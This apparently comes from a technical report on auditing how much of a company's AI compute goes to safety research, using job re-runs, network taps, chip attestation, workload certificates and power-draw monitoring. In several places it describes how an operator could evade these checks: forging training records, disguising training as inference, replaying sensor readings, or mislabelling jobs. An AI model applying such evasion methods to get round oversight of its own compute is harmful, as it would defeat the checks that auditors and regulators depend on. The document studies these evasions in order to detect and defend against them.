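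When inspectors find a hash, the developer has to supply the transcript of the run it came from. Repeating the whole run would cost as much as the original, so they choose a few pairs of neighbouring checkpoints. For each pair they load the first checkpoint, train for k steps on the recorded data, and test whether

‖Wᵢ₊ₖ − W′ᵢ₊ₖ‖ < ε,

where Wᵢ₊ₖ is the second checkpoint on record, W′ᵢ₊ₖ is the result of the repetition, and ε is a small allowance for rounding differences. The same repetition should also produce the weights in the chip's snapshot. A snapshot contains millions or billions of numbers that all depend on the settings and the data, so a different run is extremely unlikely to produce them by chance.

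### Proof of learning and the harder problem

The method of comparing checkpoints comes from research on "proof of learning", which Jia and colleagues began in 2021. They wanted developers to be able to prove that they had trained a model, for instance in a dispute over ownership. A thief might have the finished weights but would have to invent the intermediate checkpoints. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of ways to verify compliance with AI rules, groups this method with Shavit's transcripts.

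Shavit's problem is harder than the one the first proof-of-learning test addressed, because the developer itself may forge the training record. It knows the true history of the run, can change a few details, and may be willing to spend more compute on the forgery than on the original training. Researchers had already found ways to fool the first test, and Shavit left a provably secure version to future work.

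Some precautions make forgery harder. A developer could falsely claim that a snapshot contains the random weights from before training began, so Shavit would require starting weights that anyone can recalculate from a short seed. The developer could also deposit a hash of its settings and data before the run starts, when it cannot know what the snapshots will contain. Inspectors could keep some of their tests secret, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does.

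This weakness probably matters less for an audit of safety compute than for a treaty. A company that wants to report a higher safety share has little need to forge a training history, because it can count real jobs as safety research even if they only loosely qualify.

### Network taps and an isolated facility

Shavit's snapshots depend on security features inside the chips, which an owner with enough money and physical access could defeat. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a 2026 working draft by Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a system that collects evidence from the cables instead of the chips. It is designed for two rival states that distrust each other's electronics.

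A network tap copies the traffic on a cable. Taps on the links into and out of a group of servers would hash all the traffic and send the inspector only the hashes. The operator would keep the traffic itself, or a way of reproducing it, and a list of which part of the traffic belongs to which job. The operator would also calculate the hashes independently, to check that the tap sends nothing else.

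Later the inspector picks some of the hashes at random. The operator brings the matching data into an isolated facility on its own premises, where at least three sets of computers check the data against the hashes and re-run the work. The operator trusts one set, the inspector another and a third party the last, and a result leaves the facility only if all the sets agree. For heavy calculations, each party can use ordinary AI chips that it does not trust. A small trusted computer gives these chips the inputs but withholds the recorded output, so a compromised chip cannot copy it. The only parts that both sides must trust are simple optical ones, such as glass fibre splitters, which they can inspect.

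An operator fails the check if it cannot produce data matching a hash. But if a re-run has a different outcome, the cause could be a false record or a technical fault, so the two sides would need an agreed procedure for investigating it.

The system suits inference better than training. A few hundred chips can serve a model while exchanging little with the outside except requests and answers. In a large training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange updates, so the taps would have to surround the whole cluster or handle far heavier traffic. Engineers have not yet established whether taps can handle that much.

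A company audit could do without most of these precautions, but taps would also help an auditor check that the records are complete. Taps record traffic whether or not the scheduler has an entry for the job, so the auditor could ask about a period of heavy traffic that matches no entry. The auditor still wouldn't see activity on machines without a tap.

### Whether a computation can be repeated exactly

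AI chips do not always get the same result when they repeat a calculation. They round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the sum. If a chip rounded to three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 would give 1,000, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) would give 1,010. A GPU adds thousands of products in parallel, in an order that can depend on the type of chip, the software version and the batch size (the number of requests the GPU processes together).

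During inference, the order in which numbers are added is almost entirely predictable. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) tested models in two common programs, vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, at their ordinary settings. Repeat runs gave identical results, bit for bit, even on different cards from two cloud providers, as long as the chip type, software, number format, batch size and division of work among chips stayed the same. The exceptions were some models with integer weights, for which the software added numbers in whatever order they arrived.

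Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the rounding of Nvidia chips on an ordinary processor. It exactly reproduced blocks of a 4-billion-parameter model, including 71 million intermediate values in one test. An auditor therefore doesn't need the same chips as the company, though the company must record its software and batch sizes. Updating Nvidia's software changed the model's internal values by 1 to 5 percent.

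Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the weights, and Cankaya did not test it. *DASH* (2026) reports that the results of identical backward passes differed by amounts on the order of 0.0001 with ordinary software, and not at all with deterministic software, which fixes the order of additions. According to *FoldAttention* (2026), two versions of FlashAttention, a widely used program for one part of the calculation, take 24 and 19 percent longer on the backward pass in deterministic mode. With the program that *FoldAttention* introduces, a full training step for a billion-parameter model took within 0.5 percent of the usual time.

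At least one large developer says it has already made its training repeatable. DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that its software gives identical results in training and inference with "minimal performance overhead". This is the company's own account, but DeepSeek has a credible reason to want repeatable training, because engineers find faults more easily when they can repeat a run exactly.

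The reported slowdown is larger for systems serving customers. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a system's output fell 56 percent when it had to use software whose results do not depend on batch size. An auditor can avoid most of this slowdown by having the company log the batch size, which adds one number per step.

If exact repetition is impractical, an auditor can accept small differences in the results. In *OVIG* (2026), a committee repeats random parts of a training run and accepts them if the error stays within a limit measured in advance. Treaty inspectors worry that a cheat could hide messages or extra work within such a limit. Allowing small differences does little harm when counting GPU-hours, because rounding differences hardly change how long a job takes.

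### Re-running a safety team's job

In the invented record from the section on job accounting, the account "interp" held 256 GPUs for 12.5 hours, or 3,200 GPU-hours. Suppose that the job trained a model for 20,000 steps. An auditor can load one of its checkpoints, repeat 200 steps on the same type of chip, and calculate

estimated hours = GPU-hours for the sample × (steps in the job ÷ steps in the sample).

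If the record is right, the sample should take about 32 GPU-hours and produce the recorded weights. If the weights don't match, the declared code and data probably did not produce the declared result. If they match after only 8 GPU-hours, the job needed about 800 GPU-hours, and the company has to explain the other 2,400.

A difference between the company's records and the auditor's results may have an innocent explanation, such as waits for data, a restart after a fault or badly written code. A difference of 20 percent would therefore mean little, but a fourfold difference in many jobs would suggest that somebody was inflating the records. An auditor can also catch a job that never ran, since the company would have no checkpoints that pass the test. If the software is deterministic, an experiment that the company recorded twice would appear as two entries with identical results.

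The same approach works for safety research done by querying a finished model, such as searching for dangerous answers. The auditor re-runs a sample of logged requests and checks whether the named model gives the recorded answers. This also works for agents that browse the web if the log contains what they read, because the auditor can give the model the recorded text.

Re-running a job doesn't show why the company ran it. Suppose a team trained a model to refuse fewer harmless requests. The auditor can confirm the code, the data and the 3,200 GPU-hours, but must still decide whether this was safety research or product work. A pointless experiment run only to fill a quota would also pass. Re-running does help the auditor decide, because the code they are reading is very likely the code that ran.

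Re-running samples also cannot find jobs that the company left out of the log. Finding those requires outside evidence, such as network taps, invoices or Shavit's register of chips.

### Many small experiments

Shavit designed the scheme to catch a few very large training runs. The number of inspections it needs depends heavily on the size of the run. Shavit's figures assume an owner of 100,000 H100 chips and a 90 percent chance of finding evidence of each run within 30 days of its end.

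| Training run | Operations | Chips to inspect per year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 24,300 |
| PaLM | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 2,980 |
| Projected model with 280 billion parameters | 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 771 |
| Projected model with 1 trillion parameters | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 60 |

Safety experiments are often far smaller than any of these. At one snapshot per chip every ten days, the 3,200-GPU-hour job would leave about 13 snapshots. Inspectors would have to examine roughly one in six of the company's chips to have a 90 percent chance of finding at least one of those snapshots. An experiment of 20 GPU-hours would probably leave no snapshot at all.

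An auditor can estimate the safety share without finding every experiment, because snapshots taken at random times on random chips are a random sample of the company's chip-hours. The example cluster of 10,000 chips would produce about 7,000 snapshots a week. If the safety team used 60,000 of the week's 1,680,000 chip-hours, about 250 of those snapshots would come from its jobs. Matching 1,000 randomly chosen snapshots to jobs would give the team's share of 3.6 percent to within about 1.2 percentage points, and matching all 7,000 would narrow this to about 0.4. The estimate counts all the time that chips held the team's models in memory, including time when the chips were waiting.

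The greater difficulty is that the developer would have to keep a transcript of every experiment because, as Shavit acknowledges, inspectors can't tell from a snapshot whether it came from a large or a small run. Shavit considers this burden prohibitive for education and small-scale research and would like to exempt some chips. Much safety research would fall under that exemption, so an auditor couldn't check it this way.

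*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, September 2026) describes software that could make checkable training records practical for small runs. Liu and Sharma designed it to help researchers trust each other's published results. The software records a compact fingerprint of the weights and a hash of the data at every training step, and immediately repeats about 1 percent of the steps, chosen at random. If someone inserted 300 false steps, the chance that none of them would be repeated is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent.

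Liu and Sharma tested the system on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, a size that many research experiments use. On two linked GPUs, the system made training take at most 1.19 times as long and use at most 1.11 times as much memory. Their practical version relies on a disguised program that runs on the trainer's own machine, and they assume that the trainer cannot alter or imitate it. That may be reasonable for an academic leaderboard, but an auditor would want a stronger guarantee from a company that has many skilled engineers and a commitment to meet.

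The extra time would also affect the safety share. If recording adds 19 percent to every job, a team that reports 60,000 GPU-hours spent about 9,600 of them on recording. A company should state whether it counts those hours as research.

### Cost, confidentiality and what exists

Re-running samples takes little computing power. If an auditor draws 30 safety jobs of 3,200 GPU-hours each, as in Dean and Larsen's sample of projects, and repeats 1 percent of each, the check takes 960 GPU-hours. That is less than a tenth of a percent of the 1,200,000 GPU-hours that the example cluster runs in a week. For inference, Cankaya calculates that re-running 3,200 requests gives a 96 percent chance of catching a company that misreports one record in a thousand. With a large model, this would take about 30 server processors a day, even without any AI chips.

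Storage and staff time would probably cost more. A single checkpoint of the largest models can take up terabytes, and Shavit warns that developers would accept an overhead of 1 percent far more readily than one of 20 percent. Small experiments need less storage but more careful record-keeping, because researchers change code between runs and forget to save random seeds. Engineers would also have to rebuild the software for each sampled job.

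To re-run a job, somebody must load the company's weights, code and data. Shavit proposes doing this on a cluster that both sides trust, which has no outside connection and reports only whether the checks succeeded. An auditor could bring servers to the company's premises and leave them there. The auditor should control these machines, because a company that knows the recorded result could return it without doing the calculation.

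Zero-knowledge proofs, which let a company prove that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing what went into it, might one day let companies avoid showing anyone the data. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* cites a system that took 803 seconds on one GPU to prove a single pass of 2,048 tokens through a 13-billion-parameter model. At that speed, proving 300 sampled passes would take 67 GPU-hours. But a proof that hides the code and data also hides what a reviewer needs to classify the work. The draft mentions a compromise in which an AI system reads private files and answers only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error".

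Most of the larger systems are still proposals. Nobody has deployed Shavit's snapshots, and many of the chips sold before 2023 lack the security features that the snapshots need. The network-tap design is at version 0.2, and its target of adding less than 10 percent, ideally 1 percent, to the cost of the hardware is untested. One component, a device that removes hidden signals from network traffic, does not yet exist in the tamper-resistant form that a treaty would require. Cankaya's imitation of Nvidia chips works for inference on one small model, and Liu and Sharma's recorder works for training at research scale. An auditor with a company's cooperation could start without any of these systems by repeating sampled jobs from saved checkpoints on ordinary chips.

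## Hardware that signs a record of what it ran

An auditor who re-runs a job can confirm that the recorded code produces the recorded result, but not when the job first ran or on which chips. Hardware attestation, in which a chip signs a statement of its identity and the software it loaded, could supply some of the missing evidence. Chipmakers already sell AI chips with this feature, mainly so that cloud customers can check the machines they rent. Researchers have proposed extending the feature to produce a signed record of every job.

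### From a key in the chip to a signed report

A digital signature uses two matching keys. Whoever holds the private key can sign a message, and anyone can use the public key to check that nobody has altered the message since. Attestation keeps the private key inside the chip, so the chip's owner can't use it to sign a false report.

Nvidia publishes few details of its chips' security design, so Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, pieced it together from patents, talks and experiments. At the factory, Nvidia burns a unique identity key into fuses in each chip's silicon. Nobody can change this key, and only a security processor on the chip can read it. The chip signs its reports with another key derived from the first. Nvidia certifies these keys, so a verifier can tell a genuine chip from a program that imitates one.

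The next step is measurement, in which the chip calculates a hash of its firmware as it starts. A related feature, secure boot, blocks firmware that Nvidia has not signed. According to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), the hardware also prevents changes to the firmware until the next reset. Secure boot alone isn't enough, because old firmware with a known flaw still has a valid signature. The measurements let a verifier see which version the chip loaded.

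To request a report, the verifier sends the chip a random number, known as a nonce. The chip returns

report = Sign(identity, measurements, settings, nonce).

The nonce prevents the owner from presenting last month's report as today's.

Finally, the verifier compares the report with expected values. Nvidia runs a service for this that, according to Intel's documentation, uses "golden measurements" Nvidia keeps on file. The chip passes if the signature is valid, the nonce is the one the verifier sent, and the measurements match. An auditor who relies on the service has to trust Nvidia both as the maker of the chip and as the source of the expected values. Rival states might not accept that, but an auditor of an American company probably could.

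### What current chips attest

Nvidia built attestation for confidential computing, which protects data while a processor is working on it. A customer's job runs in a "trusted execution environment", a sealed part of the machine that the cloud operator cannot look into. The server also needs an Intel or AMD main processor with matching features. Nvidia's *Attestation* describes a set-up in which a verifier checks evidence from both the Nvidia processor and the main processor before it releases secrets to the job, such as the key to an encrypted model.

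The current version of Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists 31 items about a GPU that a verifier can confirm, but they answer only some of an auditor's questions. A cloud customer already knows which program it ran and for how long, so Nvidia had no need to include that in the GPU's report. An auditor would want both facts, because the auditor is examining the company that owns or rents the chips and may arrive months later.

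| Auditor's question | What Nvidia's list covers |
|---|---|
| Is the chip genuine? | Validity of the signature and certificates |
| Which chip is it? | Model and unique identifier |
| What system software is on it? | Firmware and driver versions, and whether they match the expected values |
| Are its protections on? | Whether secure boot and debugging tools are enabled |
| Is the report fresh? | Whether the nonce matches |
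| Which program did it run? | Nothing |
| For how many hours? | Nothing |
| For which project, and why? | Nothing |

A cluster could pass all of these checks while sitting idle all week. Requesting a new report every hour would confirm that the chips were switched on at those times, but an idle chip would produce the same report as a busy one.

Extra software can record which program ran. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes work by the companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab on credible records of how a model was trained. In EQTY Lab's approach, keys in the main processor and the GPU sign a record of the software present at the start. A temporary key signs any code or data the job loads later. If the developer hands over detailed logs, an auditor can check them against the signatures.

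Large jobs have been harder to cover than small ones. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne reported that Nvidia's confidential computing worked only within a single server. The version that Nvidia later made generally available for its B200 chip assigns one GPU to each sealed environment, although Nertney and Mandakolathur also describe modes for several GPUs. Nvidia advertises its newest platform, Rubin, as having the first trusted execution environment that covers a whole rack. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) said partners would begin offering it in the second half of 2026. A rack holds 72 GPUs, so the 256-GPU job in the earlier examples would need four racks, and its record would have to link reports from all of them.

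The network equipment that connects such racks can now attest too. Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* covers several of its network cards and its newest switch chip for links between GPUs. In late 2026, single-chip attestation is an ordinary commercial feature, but attestation of whole racks is only just reaching the market.

### Certificates for a workload

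The central idea in the chip section of *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) is a signed record of each job. Most of the working paper's authors are at the research organisation RAND, and it had not been peer reviewed when it appeared. It proposes six largely independent layers of verification between states: security features in chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. Each layer, if fully built, should be able to verify compliance on its own.

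In the chip layer, each job would leave a "workload certificate". The operator would first declare, in a fixed format as it loads the job, whether the job is training or inference and which memory locations or data packets will hold the model's weights, the training data and the users' data. The operator wouldn't need to declare the code separately, since loading it onto the machine reveals it.

Trusted system software, which secure boot keeps in place, then compares the operator's declaration with what the machine does. In training, for instance, the chips repeatedly combine their updates to the weights, and the weights are the cluster's main output at the end. A job declared as inference should not show that pattern. The software can run such checks immediately. It can also log the relevant data and sign a certificate for it, so a verifier can test the log later, inside a trusted execution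 environment or on a separate trusted cluster.

Baker and colleagues want to know which models, data and code a state used, so that a verifier can test them. An audit of safety compute needs the same facts to classify the work. However, the system software has a test for training but no similar test for safety research.

Baker and colleagues do not yet know how to reliably identify weights and data that an operator has disguised. This is the most difficult technical problem, but an audit of safety compute could partly avoid it. A state that breaks a treaty would have strong reasons to disguise them. A company that wants credit for safety research would rather show the auditor its experiments, so disguise is mainly a concern for the rest of its compute.

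The workloads discussed in the paper are also much larger than most safety experiments, using thousands of chips for several months. For example, 2,000 chips running for two months would use about 2.9 million GPU-hours, roughly 900 times the 3,200 used by the example job. Small jobs could still get certificates if the software issued them automatically, but an auditor would then have to sort many thousands of certificates.

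Parts of this already exist. Baker and colleagues cite a limited open-source version of workload certificates from 2023, and name Google, Huawei and Graphcore among the chip designers that had built or announced some form of confidential computing. The UK AI Security Institute has used confidential computing to run confidential safety evaluations in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy software organisation. Baker and colleagues only outline a system that gives every job a certificate and exposes missing ones.

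### Finding a certificate that is missing

A company could provide accurate certificates for its safety experiments but still inflate their share of its reported computing power by leaving out some of its other work. Baker and colleagues suggest four ways to detect such omissions.

The simplest way to detect missing certificates is a counter in each chip that can only go up. The system software adds one whenever it issues a certificate, and the verifier asks for a signed copy of the current count. If the count is 1,207 and the company hands over 1,206 certificates, one is missing. The verifier includes a nonce (a number used only once) in the request, so the company can't answer with an older, lower count.

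A chip can instead keep the certificates in its memory, as long as its power stays on. To check that it has stayed on, the verifier can give the chip a secret password at startup and ask for it later. A restart would erase both the password and the certificates, so a chip that still has the password should still have every certificate. This method suits a short inspection better than a year of normal operation, because operators restart machines for repairs and updates.

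The third method compares the computing time on the certificates with the total that the company's chips could have supplied. If each certificate includes the GPU-hours of its job, the sum should match that total. The method works best when the chips are nearly always busy. In the example cluster, the chips have no running job for 480,000 GPU-hours a week, and even an honest company would leave that time unexplained. The system software could close most of that gap by signing certificates for idle time too. If the certificates for work and idle time then came to 1,630,000 GPU-hours, the missing 50,000 would be equivalent to about 300 chips running all week.

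Under the fourth method, chips send in their certificates at regular intervals and slow down if they get no confirmation in time. This makes it hard for a company to hold back certificates, but whoever sends the confirmations could also shut down the company's business by withholding them. Baker and colleagues describe a milder version in which the company sends the confirmations itself and the verifier only observes. Even that seems excessive for an annual audit of a safety share, since a counter would be enough.

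None of these methods can detect a chip that never runs the trusted software. Certified chips could be designed not to work in a cluster with uncertified ones, which would help within a data centre. To find a separate data centre that the company has not mentioned, the auditor still needs the inventories, leases and invoices described earlier.

### A guarantee processor beside each chip

Ordinary AI chips have to put speed ahead of security. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design called FlexHEG, which would move the checking to a separate "guarantee processor". This processor would sit between the AI chip and everything outside it, where it could inspect all data and instructions going in and out. It would be small enough for outsiders to examine its full design, which its designers want to publish.

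The AI chip and the guarantee processor share a tamper-proof enclosure. If someone tries to open it, sensors trigger the deletion of the secret keys, and the device can no longer sign anything. The owner or a regulator could also choose a version that permanently disables the AI chip. Petrie and Aarne think that for claims about past work, it would be enough for tampering to leave visible traces, so an audit could use a simpler enclosure and occasional inspections.

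Guarantee processors can exchange encrypted and signed messages and combine their results. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a claim that a model's training took fewer than a certain number of operations, without the exact number. A safety share could work the same way. Suppose each of the 10,000 processors counts all the hours of its chip, tᵢ, and those with a safety label, sᵢ. Together they calculate

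safety share = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₁₀,₀₀₀) ÷ (t₁ + t₂ + … + t₁₀,₀₀₀).

For the example cluster, the result is again 3.6 percent. The processors could sign only a statement that the share is at least 3 percent, and the auditor would not learn the cluster's size or what else it does.

This would make a company less reluctant to let outsiders check its total, but the accuracy of the signed statement would depend on the labels behind it. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a FlexHEG device cannot detect what people intend to do with a result. Their example is a search for weaknesses in a computer system, which looks the same whether the user wants to repair them or exploit them.

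FlexHEG is much further from use than attestation. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne mentioned one prototype, which used detailed power measurements. They hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027, but they estimated a longer timeline for built-in hardware. Adding FlexHEG to the leading chip designs would take one to four years, and older chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to lose their importance in frontier development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. Even if a chipmaker had started that month, chips with built-in FlexHEG would not have displaced the others until between the end of 2028 and early 2033.

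Replacing the network card could be quicker, because another manufacturer can make it and operators can fit it to existing servers. Petrie and Aarne consider the card a promising place for the guarantee processor, since traffic between servers already passes through it. A year later, *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) still treated FlexHEG as a proposal and listed older hardware and large-scale attestation among the problems of putting it into practice.

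### A certificate for a safety claim

A useful certificate could be much simpler than FlexHEG. The example job from the section on job accounting ran on 256 GPUs from 09:00 to 21:30 on 3 March 2026 and belonged to the project "interp". When the job loaded, trusted system software could have signed the following record.

| Field | Entry | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | Identities of the 256 GPUs | Keys in the chips |
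| Code | Hash of the program | System software |
| Data | Hash of the dataset and starting weights | System software |
| Start | 2026-03-03T09:00 | Protected clock |
| Nonce | Random number that the auditor issued at 08:55 | Auditor |
| Count | 1,207 | Counter in the hardware |
| Project label | interp, safety research | Company |

When the job ends, the software signs a second record and links it to the first:

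C₁ = Sign(devices, code, data, start, nonce, count, label)

C₂ = Sign(H(C₁), end time, H(result)),

where H is a hash function. The two times and the list of devices give the job's 3,200 GPU-hours. If the company changes the label afterwards, the signature on C₁ no longer matches, and neither does the hash of C₁ inside C₂.

The nonce proves that the software signed C₁ after 08:55. If the company sends a hash of C₁ to the auditor by 09:10, the auditor knows that the company attached the label between those two times, even if the clock was wrong. The job still had more than twelve hours to run, so nobody could have chosen the label after seeing the job's result.

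This prevents a company from quietly reclassifying a job as safety research after seeing the results. Suppose a team tests a training method meant to make a model better at programming. The method fails, but the model happens to refuse more dangerous requests. At the end of the quarter, a manager short of safety hours might sincerely describe the job as safety research. The certificate would still have the original label, and the manager would have to argue openly for a correction. If the company instead reran the job with a safety label, the two certificates would contain the same code and data hashes.

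The certificate does not prove that the label is true. If an employee labels a product-tuning job "safety research," the software still signs the record.

Much of the benefit doesn't require special hardware. As described earlier, a company can send an auditor the hashes of its ordinary job records every night, so that it can't change the labels later without the auditor noticing. Sending each hash when the job starts would fix the labels before the results are known. The hardware signature adds evidence that the record was true when the company made it, meaning that the named chips did load the named code. With an ordinary log, the auditor has to take the company's word for that or re-run a sample of the jobs.

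The code hash also helps auditors classify the work. An auditor can ask for the program behind a certificate and check that its hash matches the certified one, which shows that the company did not alter the program for the audit. The auditor could also have an agreed AI model assign the label. The model would read the code and research plan inside a trusted execution environment, and the hardware would sign the result. Readers would then know that a fixed procedure had produced the label, although the model could still be wrong.

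### Cost and older chips

Security researchers have repeatedly found ways around the protections in leading companies' chips, and makers often cannot fix such flaws in hardware they have already sold. Petrie and Aarne think that signed records from today's trusted execution environments may still be good enough for domestic regulation, because a company would struggle to hide a major effort to defeat them. Such an effort would need skilled engineers, any of whom could report it.

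For a company that already owns chips with attestation, the main burdens would be software, staff time and some lost speed. Petrie and Aarne estimate very roughly that encrypting all the traffic on an H100's fast links to other GPUs would take about 3 percent of the chip's computing power, and encrypting its memory traffic about 11 percent. For FlexHEG, they guess that developers would accept extra costs of 1 to 2 percent in typical cases and 5 percent if a regulation required it. At $30,000 per chip, the price Baker and colleagues use, 1 to 2 percent would be $3 million to $6 million for the example cluster.

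Replacing chips would cost far more. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion. At that rate, replacing the 10,000 chips in the example cluster would cost $300 million, which is too much to spend on auditing a team that uses 3.6 percent of them.

Older chips that cannot sign certificates matter much more for a limit on capabilities research than for a promised minimum of safety research. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 chips, a fifth of capacity, are of this kind. An auditor enforcing a limit has to consider that capabilities research may be running on them. To prove a minimum, the company only needs certificates for the safety work. It can leave the older chips out of the scheme as long as it counts their hours in the total, which the auditor can take from the inventory.

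The safety team's 60,000 GPU-hours a week would fit on about 360 chips running continuously. The company could therefore begin by reserving a few hundred chips with attestation for safety research. Buying them new would cost roughly $11 million. That would also spare the safety team from working on the oldest hardware, as OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly had to.

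## Reading the type of work from power use

A signed certificate is only as reliable as the chip and system software that produce it, but a power meter on the supply cable depends on neither. A chip's power use varies with the calculations it does, so an auditor who owns the meter can compare the chip's activity with the company's log. Three studies from late 2026 tested how much these readings reveal about the type of work. The readings can distinguish training from inference on a single chip and probably across a whole site, but nobody has used them to distinguish safety research from capabilities research.

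### Why training and inference draw power differently

In each training step, a chip runs data through the model (the forward pass), does the backward pass described earlier, and then adjusts the weights (the optimizer update). Inference needs only forward passes and has two phases. The model first processes the user's prompt, then generates the answer token by token.

| Activity | What limits the chip | Effect on power |
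|---|---|---|
| Forward and backward passes in training | Arithmetic | High draw |
| Optimizer update | Moving numbers in and out of memory | Short dip |
| Exchange of results between chips in a large training run | The network | All chips dip together, about once a second |
| Reading a prompt | Arithmetic | Short burst of high draw |
| Writing an answer | Moving numbers in and out of memory | Lower draw without a fixed rhythm |
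| Idle | Nothing | Low draw |

The chips in a training run work in sync, so their power use peaks at the same time. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites measurements from cloud data centres in which training came within about 3 percent of the hardware's maximum power rating, while inference stayed about 21 percent below it.

AI chips have built-in power sensors, but the operator's software reads them. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, warn that an operator could invent those readings or replay old ones. An auditor can avoid this problem by putting their own probe on the cable. The operator then has to change the work itself to change the measurements, which usually slows the work down. However, the auditor needs physical access to the hardware and a way to protect the probe from tampering.

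### Recognising training or checking a declaration

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) distinguishes two ways an auditor can use power readings. The first is to build a general classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to tell training from inference and then sorts readings from any operator's chips. The second is to record a signature of each approved workload on the operator's own chips while an inspector reads the code to confirm what is running. Afterwards, the inspector only checks that the readings stay close to a recorded signature, and asks to see the code again if they don't.

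Scher and Thiergart doubt that general classifiers would work against a hostile state. Power draw is a coarse measure, and they expect that a state could disguise training with a modest loss of speed. The operator may also use models, software or chips that the classifier wasn't trained on. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about signatures, because a cheater would have to imitate one workload closely. They note that domestic regulators face an easier task, since companies are less capable than states, more law-abiding and more exposed to whistleblowers.

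### One chip and 42 programs

Gargiulo and Kulp built a general classifier. They clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200, a newer chip than the H100, and measured the current ten million times a second. They ran 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, each in inference and in three forms of training, and 25 non-AI workloads, including an idle chip. They made ten five-second recordings of each of these 93 workloads, 930 in total.

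The classifier first determines whether a recording shows AI work, and then whether that work is training or inference. On models that were not in its training data, it was right 97 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for always guessing "training", the most common answer. The optimizer update was the clearest sign of training. Very fast sampling was unnecessary, since accuracy was still about 95 percent at 38,000 readings a second.

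Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised training as inference in four ways and made another 680 recordings. They tested a classifier on each disguise after it had learned from the other three. It caught at least 99 percent of the training under three of the disguises and between 48 and 88 percent under the remaining one. Adding a rule designed for that disguise raised the rate to at least 98 percent. In the cases they measured, disguise slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. That is a large slowdown for a company to accept, but the classifier may miss much of the training under a disguise it has not learned from.

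During inference in this experiment, the models only read prompts and never wrote answers, though writing answers is a large part of the work a chatbot's chips do. The 97 percent result therefore comes from a simpler task than an auditor would face.

### Comparing activity with a declaration

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested the signature approach in November, also on a single H200. The declared activities were reading prompts, writing answers and sitting idle. A program learned what the current looks like during these activities, without any examples of AI training, and then scored each later five-second window by how unusual it was.

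The program flagged at least 99.9 percent of the windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. It wrongly flagged 0.6 percent of windows in which the model was writing answers and 0.1 percent of idle windows. Kimpson also ran it as a continuous monitor that raised an alarm when three of five successive windows looked unusual. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden within declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

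That rate may understate false alarms during inference, because the chip ran inference for less than half an hour of the 8.8 hours and was idle for the rest. Kimpson calculates that the true rate during inference could be as high as 6.3 alarms an hour. Even if each chip raised only one false alarm every 8.8 hours, the 10,000 chips in the example cluster would produce about 190,000 a week. An auditor would have to monitor only a sample of the chips, or follow up only alarms that last.

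An alarm shows that the work was undeclared, but not whether it was training. Programs unrelated to AI kept the alarm on almost constantly and produced scores in the same range as training did. Kimpson compares such an alarm to an anomaly in a nuclear inspection, which prompts an inquiry but proves nothing by itself.

The recorded signatures need as much care as the monitoring. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recordings, the monitor raised alarms during 99.97 percent of declared idle time, so an inspector would notice the mistake at once. Other faults in the recordings, accidental or deliberate, made the monitor miss hidden training without raising any alarm on declared work. Kimpson therefore recommends that the verifier witness the recordings, spread them over several days, and regularly test the monitor with known training.

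Kimpson also tried Gargiulo and Kulp's published classifiers on the new recordings. The version trained on examples of disguised training labelled every window of declared prompt-reading as training. The version trained without those examples mislabelled 2.4 percent of those windows but missed one hidden training run completely. The two experiments sampled the current differently, which may partly explain these errors. A classifier that is 97 percent accurate in one set-up can still be badly wrong in another on the same type of chip.

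Signatures suit the computing a company uses to serve customers better than the computing it uses for research. A chip that serves one popular model does much the same work for weeks. But a safety team may run a new experiment every day, and under this approach somebody would have to witness and record each new kind of workload before the monitor could accept it. Kimpson used one small model, with 168 million parameters, and did not test how the effort grows when an operator declares many workloads.

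### From one chip to a whole site

Putting a probe on every chip would be a large installation, so auditors would prefer a meter for each rack or one where power enters the building. Such a meter might take about ten readings a second, a million times fewer than Gargiulo and Kulp's probe, and it measures only the total power used by everything inside. The optimizer update on a single chip is too small to see in that total, but the rhythm of a large training run is still visible because thousands of chips use less power at the same moment, when they exchange results. Published estimates put this drop at about 30 percent. If the whole example cluster worked on one run, its power use could swing by almost 4 megawatts every second or so.

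*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a program that looks for this rhythm and follows it as it speeds up or slows down. With five minutes of readings, the program detected at least 96 percent of training runs and raised a false alarm on 1 percent of sites that were running inference. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second, so the electricity bills described earlier would be useless here.

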